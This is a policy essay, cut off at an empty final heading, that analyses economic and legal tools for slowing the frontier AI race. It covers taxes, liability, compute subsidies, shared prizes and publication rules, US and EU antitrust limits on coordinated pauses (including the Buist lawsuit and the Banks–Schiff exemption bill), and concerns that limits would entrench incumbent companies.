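A developer can't avoid a tax paid in advance by going bankrupt, but the government has to know how much to charge. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic about harm than the regulator. If the developer pays only after harm occurs, it expects to pay little and keeps building. An advance tax can use the regulator's estimate of the harm to others. But the developer would also suffer some of the harm, and an optimistic developer underestimates that part. The right tax therefore depends on what the developer privately believes. If the regulator asked, every developer would say it was worried, because worried developers would pay less.

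Their solution is to require testing and approval. When the harm is very uncertain, the regulator allows only a trial with a limited number of users, then decides from the results whether to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, this produces the best outcome without the regulator needing to know what developers believe, and it still works when damages exceed what a developer can pay. An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), recommended combining mandatory testing with liability, which came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap.

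That model has only one developer, so it doesn't include a race. Qi includes a rival and finds that a tax equal to the harm from each release delays release from about 0.4 years to 0.8, while the best date would be 2.6 years. The tax closes 54% of the welfare gap between the untaxed outcome and the best one. Each company still wants to release before the other, so closing the rest of the gap requires a minimum quality standard. Both papers study the release of models, and neither paper's standard would stop a company from using an untested model in its own research.

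The race game run by Fernández Domingos and Han also suggests that, beyond some level, higher penalties don't make people more careful. Players took no more care when the maximum risk of losing everything rose from 60% to 90%. Executives with billions at stake may respond more strongly to such an increase.

### Subsidies and the price of compute

Companies are less likely to resist a subsidy than a tax. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use chatbots. The developer may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Fines and audits increase safety but reduce profits, and strict rules could drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, at public expense. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal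 advice, but not catastrophes.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period, would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Customers would give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period.

That calculation includes only one company. In Gan's model of the race, companies respond to better safety by developing models faster, which cancels part of the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh find that a permanent race would remain possible even if safety advanced almost as fast as companies can develop models. Voluntary funding is also unreliable. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, but it later disbanded the team it had set up for that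 work.

Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Such a tax would also make compute more expensive, which could help or hurt safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Three numbers determine the result:

- α measures how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it.
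- β measures the same for performance.
- θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

If a company multiplies both kinds of compute by c, it multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and higher prices make every company halve both kinds. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 0.5, they fall by 16%. For identical companies, more expensive compute therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

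A government could also subsidise compute for one company. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can't compete, and the company can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse by intensifying the race. When companies disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often safer to subsidise the less worried one than the more cautious one. The lead takes some pressure off the less worried company, and its rival is less inclined to skimp on safety to catch up.

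Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, so the patterns are not proven to hold in general. The result for large subsidies also assumes that companies care about speed only as a way to win. A company that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might use the cheap chips to go faster. Nobody appears to have tested the condition on θ directly at a frontier company, so a government can't yet tell whether a chip tax would make AI safer.

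### Sharing the prize

In a windfall commitment, a company promises to give away much of any extraordinary profit it makes from AI. Suppose every company in the three-company example promises to keep only $100 billion of the $300 billion prize and give the rest to the public. Delaying by a month then lowers a company's expected winnings by about $1.7 billion instead of $5 billion, and the risk, according to Gan's results, is 49% instead of 75%.

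Giving the money to rivals would slow the race more. If the three companies split the other $200 billion equally, each would also have more to lose in a catastrophe, and under Gan's formulas, the risk would be between 33% and 49%. If they split the whole prize equally, no company would gain more by winning than by losing, and the risk would fall to 12%. An agreement like that would nearly merge the companies' profits and weaken their incentive to make better products.

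These calculations treat the prize as money. Trout points out that the industry's leaders talk about AGI in existential terms. Smaller profits are unlikely to slow down someone who thinks the winner will decide humanity's future.

OpenAI has made two promises that could weaken the incentive to race. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Its 2018 charter promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter left the details to later agreements, so a rival would have had difficulty enforcing the promise.

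A leading company may find it easier to get a rival to leave the race in return for help when its lead is large. Jensen and colleagues describe work by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in which the leader gains by sharing some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to drop out, provided the laggard is not too close behind. The leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so each can still expect to win and may be less willing to make such a deal.

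### Publishing everything

Gan finds that a policy of having every company publish all its capability findings immediately would remove both reasons to hurry. The companies would all work from the same frontier. A company that made a discovery would help its rivals as much as itself, so its odds of winning the prize would not change.

Publishing also removes the hazard externality. Suppose one of three companies does enough extra research to arrive a month earlier. If it keeps its findings private, it gains a month, worth r, and adds V/3 to the industry's hazard. If all three share their findings, the same research moves everyone forward by only a third of a month. The company's gain shrinks to r/3, while the added hazard is still V/3. It therefore slows down whenever V is greater than r, as companies would under a common rule. In the baseline, research falls to 0.06% of compute and the risk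 falls to 6%.

Requiring companies to publish their research would weaken the incentive to race only if they published all of it immediately. A company that published six months late would keep a six-month lead, which in Gan's contest raises its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to 44%. Companies would also want to keep their best research private, because only private research could win them the prize. Foreign companies could use the findings without publishing their own. A rule for American companies would therefore have to limit foreign access, which is hard once the research is public.

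Partial openness could speed up the race. In Qi's model, a slower company may release its AI model for free to weaken the leader's advantage. The leader expects this and releases sooner, to make money before its advantage shrinks. Qi thinks this helps explain why Meta gave away its Llama models.

Publication also spreads dangerous knowledge, much as open-weight models do. Criminals could use a published method for making models better at hacking. Gan defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so his 6% figure leaves out deliberate misuse. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities, including their misuse, would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, which was higher than their estimate for competitive dynamics. Companies could publish only their safety findings, which would usually be less dangerous, but they would keep the private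 leads that make racing worthwhile.

### Compared with a speed limit

| Policy | What the government must know | What could defeat it | Cost to useful innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Who caused the harm and how much, afterwards | Bankruptcy, or harm that nobody can trace | Low if courts judge harm accurately |
| Tax or premium paid in advance | How much risk each company creates | Pressure to lower the estimates | High if the estimates are too high |
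| Tax on chips | How safety and performance respond to compute | Use of chips in other countries | Harmless uses also become more expensive |
| Shared prize | Each company's profits from AI | Broken promises and creative accounting | Less reward for better products |
| Full publication | Whether companies publish everything | Secret research and foreign readers | Little reward for discoveries |
| Limit on research compute | How companies use their chips | Research disguised as other work | Useful and dangerous advances both arrive later |

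A tax, like the risk limit that the AI Futures Project considered, rewards a company for finding safer ways to develop models, but it depends on risk estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. Liability needs the least information in advance, so it works well for accidents that companies can afford to pay for. For larger disasters, regulators have to rely mainly on a standard or a speed limit.

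Qi finds that one kind of speed limit, a mandatory wait before release, makes models worse if companies have to stop improving them during the wait, because each company submits its model earlier to keep its place in the race.

Shrinking the prize would make a speed limit easier to enforce. In the example, if a company secretly broke the limit and arrived a month early, its better odds of winning would be worth about $5 billion if the winner kept the whole prize, but only about $1.7 billion if the winner kept a third.

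## May AI companies lawfully agree to slow down?

No American law limits the speed of AI development, so for now the leading companies can slow down together only by agreeing among themselves. A company may slow down alone, and rivals may jointly ask the government to slow them all down. But if rivals privately agree to slow down, they risk breaking antitrust law, even if they fear a catastrophe.

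### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The companies can then try to show a benefit, such as a better product that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

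Some agreements are so rarely good for competition that courts condemn them without weighing their effects in each case. Such agreements are called per se illegal, and the usual examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output. Restricting output is included because it has the same result as fixing prices. If sellers who used to supply 100 units at $80 agree to supply only 80, buyers bid against each other and the price rises, even though nobody agreed on a price.

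Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk applies this rule to AI in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). In agreeing to pause, rival companies would promise each other not to build or launch anything new for a while, which looks like a restriction of output. If a court saw it that way, the agreement would be illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons.

The companies could reply that they would still sell their existing models and could use the chips freed from research to serve more customers. The Supreme Court also reserves per se illegality for kinds of agreement that courts know well, and a pause in AI research is new to them. A pause that starts only when a model fails a safety test therefore has a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason. The companies could still lose under that test, because the Supreme Court has refused to accept safety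 as a justification for limiting competition.

### Three cases about holding back

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). It held that courts applying the rule of reason consider only how an agreement affects competition, so defendants can't argue that competition itself is dangerous. It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

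Safety can still count when customers want it, because a more reliable product is a benefit to competition. But a court may well not count the hazard externality, because it falls on people other than the customers. Suppose a pause costs customers $1 billion in delayed products and prevents $10 billion of expected harm, only $0.5 billion of it to customers. Society gains $9 billion, but a judge who counts only the effects on customers would find a loss of $0.5 billion.

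Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. That is possible, but the risks of AI differ from those of a collapsing bridge mainly in scale. A collapsing bridge can also kill people outside the transaction, and the Court still ruled against the engineers.

Two cases about cars come closer to an agreement on the pace of development. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and to delay installing some of them. The companies settled later that year without admitting the allegations, and accepted a court order, called a consent decree, that barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The government was thus willing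 to treat an agreement to develop more slowly as an antitrust violation, but because the companies settled, no court decided whether it was one.

In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded for more than five years to avoid competing on technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. They did this partly by coordinating the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because it had reported the cartel. All three admitted taking part. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development.

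A pause by AI companies would be much easier to defend morally than the carmakers' agreement, because it would hold back a dangerous product rather than a cleaner one. Legally the two are similar, since in both cases rivals agree to develop less than they would have if they were competing. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the fluid tanks and shared quality standards for the fluid. A common method for testing AI models resembles those standards, but an agreed ceiling on capability is closer to the agreement on tank sizes, which the Commission found unlawful.

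### Agreeing, copying and lobbying

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a company that slows down by itself does not violate it. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks is lawful if Anthropic made it alone. If OpenAI noticed the delay and independently decided that it had time to delay too, that would also be lawful. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one.

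But an agreement can be unwritten and even unspoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the demand with each other. Each knew that the plan would work only if the others joined.

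Conditional promises to slow down can create legal risk. Anthropic, for example, says it will slow down if the whole industry does. This is probably lawful as a description of its own policy, but it also resembles an offer to competitors. If companies used the monitoring and threats that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a plaintiff would cite them as proof of a conspiracy. Felstead similarly argues that commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more effective but also help to prove that an agreement exists.

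Companies have much more freedom when they lobby. Under a doctrine that began with *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), rivals may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. July's pacing statement asked the US government to support an international effort, so it carries fairly low legal risk.

The protection covers the request but not every way companies might pressure the government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. AI companies would face the same problem if they jointly stopped training models until Congress passed a law.

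### From threat reports to price-fixing

The table roughly ranks the kinds of cooperation that AI companies might want. The actual risk would depend on the terms of each agreement.

| Conduct | Risk under section 1 | What makes it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Low | Adding prices, costs or launch plans |
| Testing each other's models | Low to moderate | Access to unreleased models |
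| Common safety standards | Moderate | Shutting out a rival, or limiting capability |
| Coordinated pause | High | Binding promises and penalties for leaving |
| Price-fixing | Illegal per se | No justification counts |

Companies already share some threat information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an arrangement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A warning that criminals have found a way around a model's safeguards helps every company protect its users. If the warning also gives the sender's next launch date, rivals learn how long they can wait before they need to improve their models or cut prices.

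In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain this limit. Both companies also had commercial reasons to keep their unreleased models from a competitor.

Common standards are usually lawful, but companies can abuse them. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join a private fire-safety association and vote down plastic conduit. Governments routinely copied the association's code into law, but the Supreme Court refused in 1988 to treat the scheme as lobbying protected from antitrust liability. An AI standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet would raise similar suspicions. A standard that capped how capable a model may be would have much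 the same effect as a pause.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose work Felstead discusses, proposed the best-developed plan for a pause. Testers would check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had dealt with the danger.

According to Felstead, the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the risk is small, but so is the likely effect. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Between these two, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might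 conclude that the separate contracts amount to a single agreement.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Subscribers took this question to court six days after Amodei called for coordinated limits. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in Northern California. They seek an injunction and treble damages (three times their loss). Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent all paying subscribers to these services nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

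The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the supportive replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptances. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, as Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly took an antitrust risk.

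The claimed harm is that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. Suppose an illegal agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, so that each subscriber lost $1 a month. With ten million subscribers, the loss would be $10 million a month, or $30 million once the damages were tripled. Even a small effect on quality could be expensive for the companies, though the plaintiffs would have to prove that effect.

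The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They have little need to, because under *Professional Engineers* even a sincere fear of competition is not a defence. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, seems to share those safety concerns. He warned that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

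The case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. The public statements set no speed, date or limit on training, so it is hard to say what would break such a deal. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Amodei's essay was partly a request for government help, which the companies can call lobbying. Lehane's statement is better evidence because it describes actual cooperation, but the three companies may have been working on something lawful, such as common tests.

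Harm will also be hard to prove. When the plaintiffs sued, any slowdown was less than a week old. In November Anthropic released a more capable model at a 20% lower price. The plaintiffs could argue that without the agreement the model would have been even better or arrived sooner, but they would need evidence of what the companies had planned. Anthropic's training delay gives them something more concrete to investigate. To use it, they would have to show that Anthropic delayed because of an agreement and not for its own security reasons.

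I would expect the companies to ask the judge to dismiss the case for failing to describe a real agreement.

If the court lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question executives under oath, which could produce much better evidence than the public statements. The press reports about the case are from September, before the companies had answered the complaint.

### How much does the law deter cooperation?

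Felstead mainly argues that legal uncertainty discourages cooperation even when cooperation is legal. A company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, treble damages, class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. The company's lawyers may therefore advise against a joint project that would probably survive in court. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination are permissible.

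The evidence for this chilling effect comes largely from the companies, which would benefit from looser rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have cooperated for several weeks, so the law has not stopped all cooperation. The effect is probably strongest for a coordinated pause, where the legal danger is real and not just perceived.

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities needs special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the Chamber's report, says most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because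 the major developers' incentives don't ensure safety.

One contributor thought the rule of reason in existing law was enough for legitimate cooperation. Another objected that weighing safety against lost competition is arguably what *Professional Engineers* forbids, and that allowing it would invite companies to defend their agreements by citing any other social goal. The objection is convincing for a pause, which mainly benefits people outside the market. It matters much less for threat reports and joint tests, which barely restrict competition.

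*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". It proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Even if the paper is right about the companies' motives, a pause that requires an agreement between companies would still be legally risky. Someone who wants a pause but distrusts the companies therefore has good reason to prefer a law that imposes one.

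### Four routes to permission

| Route | Could it allow a pause? | Would it block private lawsuits? | Would it bind a company that refuses to join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Only as far as the agencies' own enforcement goes | No | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Not as it stands | No, but it can limit damages | No |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Yes | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose | No |
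| Law requiring a slowdown | Yes | Largely | Yes |

Guidance from the antitrust agencies is the quickest option. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan.

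Guidelines and letters don't bind private plaintiffs or courts, so neither would have prevented *Buist*. Informal support from officials protects companies even less. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price scheme by showing that government employees had tacitly approved it. President Trump's signature on September's accord therefore does not by itself protect the safety-standards meetings that the companies promised to hold.

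The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to plaintiffs' actual losses rather than triple that amount. Joint safety tests might qualify. But the law expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent process with time limits and reviews. Congress would have to say that safety counts as a justification. If it only moved pauses from per se illegality to the rule of reason, companies would still have to contend with *Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a safety justification for restricting competition.

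A law requiring every frontier company to stop at a specified capability level would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. It is also the only one of the four solutions that would bind every company. An antitrust exemption lets willing companies slow down, but in Gan's model each of them would gain by breaking the agreement, and a company that never joined could race ahead.

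### What the Banks–Schiff bill allows

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bill to create an antitrust exemption on 23 July 2026. Schiff's office presents it as a defence against foreign adversaries who copy American models (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Banks's office (2026) calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor".

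The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about AI security risks and also agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training, use or release of AI. The risks it covers include weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes these dangers substantially more likely. A coordinated pause on recursive self-improvement could therefore qualify.

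The bill attaches several conditions:

- Before they start, the companies must give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.
- Reducing that risk must be their exclusive purpose, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other purpose.
- If someone sues, the companies have to prove their good faith and their purpose.
- The attorney general can seek an injunction if the companies fail to prove this, or if the slowdown is likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by helping a hostile country's AI programme.

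Under the bill, companies need only give notice of a pause, not get approval. The bill sets no maximum length for a pause and keeps the notices secret, so customers might never learn what their suppliers had agreed to. It would also leave companies with some of the uncertainty that Felstead describes, because they would have to prove their purpose after a lawsuit had begun. A pause could save a company billions in compute, and a plaintiff would surely argue that the savings were part of the motive.

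An earlier version gave the government more control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered in June, required notice to the FTC as well as the attorney general. Either could remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or were otherwise unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the July bill, the attorney general has to prove a case in court, on narrower grounds.

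The exemption's prospects are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. According to the *Buist* complaint, Congress had enacted no exemption by 18 September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies one. If the July bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

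### Can an exemption cover pace but not prices?

Congress could allow agreements on pace and keep agreements on price illegal. The July bill doesn't quite do this. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation among the things that stay illegal. But the bill's clause prohibiting them refers only to the part on sharing information, not to the part on agreements to delay or limit AI.

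An ordinary price cartel would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but the gap could matter in less obvious cases. Companies might agree on a high minimum price for models with strong hacking skills and argue that this limits dangerous use. They might agree that one will hold back biology models and another cybersecurity models, which would leave each with less competition. Or they might refuse to supply a company that won't join the pause. Congress could close most of the gap by extending the clause to both parts of the exemption.

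A pause is harder to enforce than to draft, because the information needed to enforce it could also help a price cartel. Cartels often break down because members secretly give customers discounts. To check a limit on research compute, someone has to know how many chips each company uses for research and how many it uses to serve customers. A rival with those figures could estimate the company's costs and spare capacity. An independent auditor should therefore collect the data and tell the other companies only whether everyone is complying. Companies should not discuss prices, customers or launch dates in meetings about the pause.

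A pause could affect prices even if every company obeyed a ban on price agreements. If a pause had postponed Anthropic's November launch by six months, a customer might have kept paying $100 instead of $80 for the same job. For 1,000 jobs a month, the difference would have been $120,000 over the six months.

A pause could do less harm if companies used the chips freed from research to compete harder with the models they already had. An antitrust exemption would be easier to justify if it covered only development and internal use, expired after a fixed period, and required the Justice Department to approve each pause and publish its terms. Regulators could then watch prices and how much computing reaches customers, and refuse to renew a pause if companies were leaving chips idle to keep prices up.

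### Europe has its own veto

An American exemption would not protect the companies from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and expressly mentions limits on technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, its maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion.

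European law is somewhat more open to wider benefits. An agreement can be exempt from the ban if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, the broad social benefits of some sustainability agreements can count, provided that the consumers in the market substantially overlap with the people who benefit. AI companies could argue by analogy that their customers would be among the victims of a catastrophe. But the guidelines were not written with AI in mind, and the companies would have to show that a pause was indispensable.

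The companies would be in a stronger position if an American law required them to slow down, because Article 101 applies only to conduct that companies choose. An exemption like the one in the Banks–Schiff bill would leave the choice to them, so the EU could still fine them for a pause that was legal in the United States.

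## Would limits on the race entrench the leading companies?

The companies that want permission to slow down together would also profit if nobody could catch up with them. In October 2026 the Trump administration called their request for a broad antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. (In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors out.) Critics say laws can also protect the leading companies, because a rule that applies to every company can harm newcomers more than leaders.

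### How a limit could protect incumbents

Much of the cost of obeying a safety law is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose tests, audits and reports cost each developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 20% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $100 million. It is 4% for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold at which California's heavier duties begin.

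A slowdown could also preserve the companies' current ranking. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some index of capability, a follower's scores 90, and both gain a point a month. The follower needs ten months to reach the leader's current score. If a rule halves both companies' rate of progress, the gap is still ten points, but the follower needs twenty months to reach that score.

A ceiling on capability has the opposite effect. If the ceiling starts at 100 and rises by half a point a month, it slows only the leader, and the follower catches up after twenty months. Pacing works similarly in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader far enough above the safety threshold pauses until the follower, going at full speed, catches up. A leader that cared only about its position would therefore prefer a limit on everyone's speed to a ceiling.

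The AI Futures Project's limit of 5% of compute for capability research could be especially hard on newcomers. An incumbent with two million chips could use 100,000 of them for this research, while a newcomer with 100,000 chips could use only 5,000. The newcomer would also have to find customers for another 70,000 chips before it had much to sell. A fixed number of research chips that any company may use, whatever its size, would solve most of this problem.

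A freeze would do more harm if the leading companies could still be overtaken. The International Center for Law & Economics, arguing against aggressive antitrust enforcement, describes a market with several serious contenders and no inevitable winner. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, and a freeze at the wrong moment would have prevented that.

Incumbents can also shape the rules, because governments depend on their expertise. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, points out that the British and American AI safety institutes set many testing standards with companies such as Scale AI, or adopted standards that those companies had set. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to build on practices that frontier developers already follow. Such a law would require OpenAI to change little, while a newcomer with a different method might have to change it.

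In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published by the Canadian AI company Cohere, its chief executive Aidan Gomez draws a warning from the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital. It designated three rating firms and never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and the companies whose bonds they rated were paying them. They later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. Amodei's June proposal to let the government authorise private testers could go wrong in the same way if the criteria were vague or secret.

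Felstead warns that companies discussing the pace of development can end up discussing prices and customers too. Even lawful talks give an advantage to the companies that take part. Cohere, for example, did not sign September's White House accord, so Google and OpenAI could start preparing for a new standard from the signatories' meetings before Cohere learned of it.

Open-weight developers have the most to lose, because they cannot meet some safety duties. In June Amodei proposed letting the government reverse a release. Anthropic can switch off a model that runs in data centres it controls, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A law requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its models would in effect ban open weights above the threshold and remove the free models that hold down the leaders' prices.

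Open models still pose a real danger. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that without intervention, today's frontier risks will eventually come from open-source models. A fairer rule would set the same maximum risk for all models and test open ones without their safeguards, since users can remove those. Some open models would still fail, but because of what they can do rather than because they are open.

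Companies have taken sides on this partly according to their interests. In July nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the administration to protect open-source AI. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, that OpenAI joined after a short delay, and that Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic competes with those models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that open-source development may be only an imperfect substitute for other competition, so protecting open models may not be enough to keep the market competitive.

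### Critics who want different things

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes Amodei's plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and that the company can revise whenever they get in its way. He wants the government to enforce the rules, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive.

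Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators' pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of an employee's pay to apply for a job at Anthropic eventually. If the company's backers pay the evaluator a matching salary, the evaluator depends on them. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's fraud came to light.

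Hanley and Rao also want the US government to lead, with industry safety talks only as a stopgap. The political theorist Hélène Landemore trusts neither governments nor companies to set the pace. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes an independent citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity.

David Sacks worries that regulation will reach too far and damage start-ups. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and keep their profits higher than competition would allow.

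Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. He calls the leading companies' plan "a cartel by any other name". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, uses similar language in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), though he calls coordinated safety efforts "a very hard problem".

Gomez has a stake too. In a June commentary in Fortune (2026), he argues for many competing providers because "a monopoly of intelligence is inherently brittle". The same month, a news article in Fortune (2026) valued Cohere's planned combination with the German company Aleph Alpha at around $20 billion and reported Cohere's argument that governments should "back champions and not spread our bets". A government-backed champion would also be protected from competition.

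Karpf would welcome a strong new agency, while Sacks would be alarmed by one. A legislator therefore can't use the capture argument to decide whether to regulate more or less. It is only a reason to look closely at who benefits from each rule.

### Who gains, who pays first and who is covered

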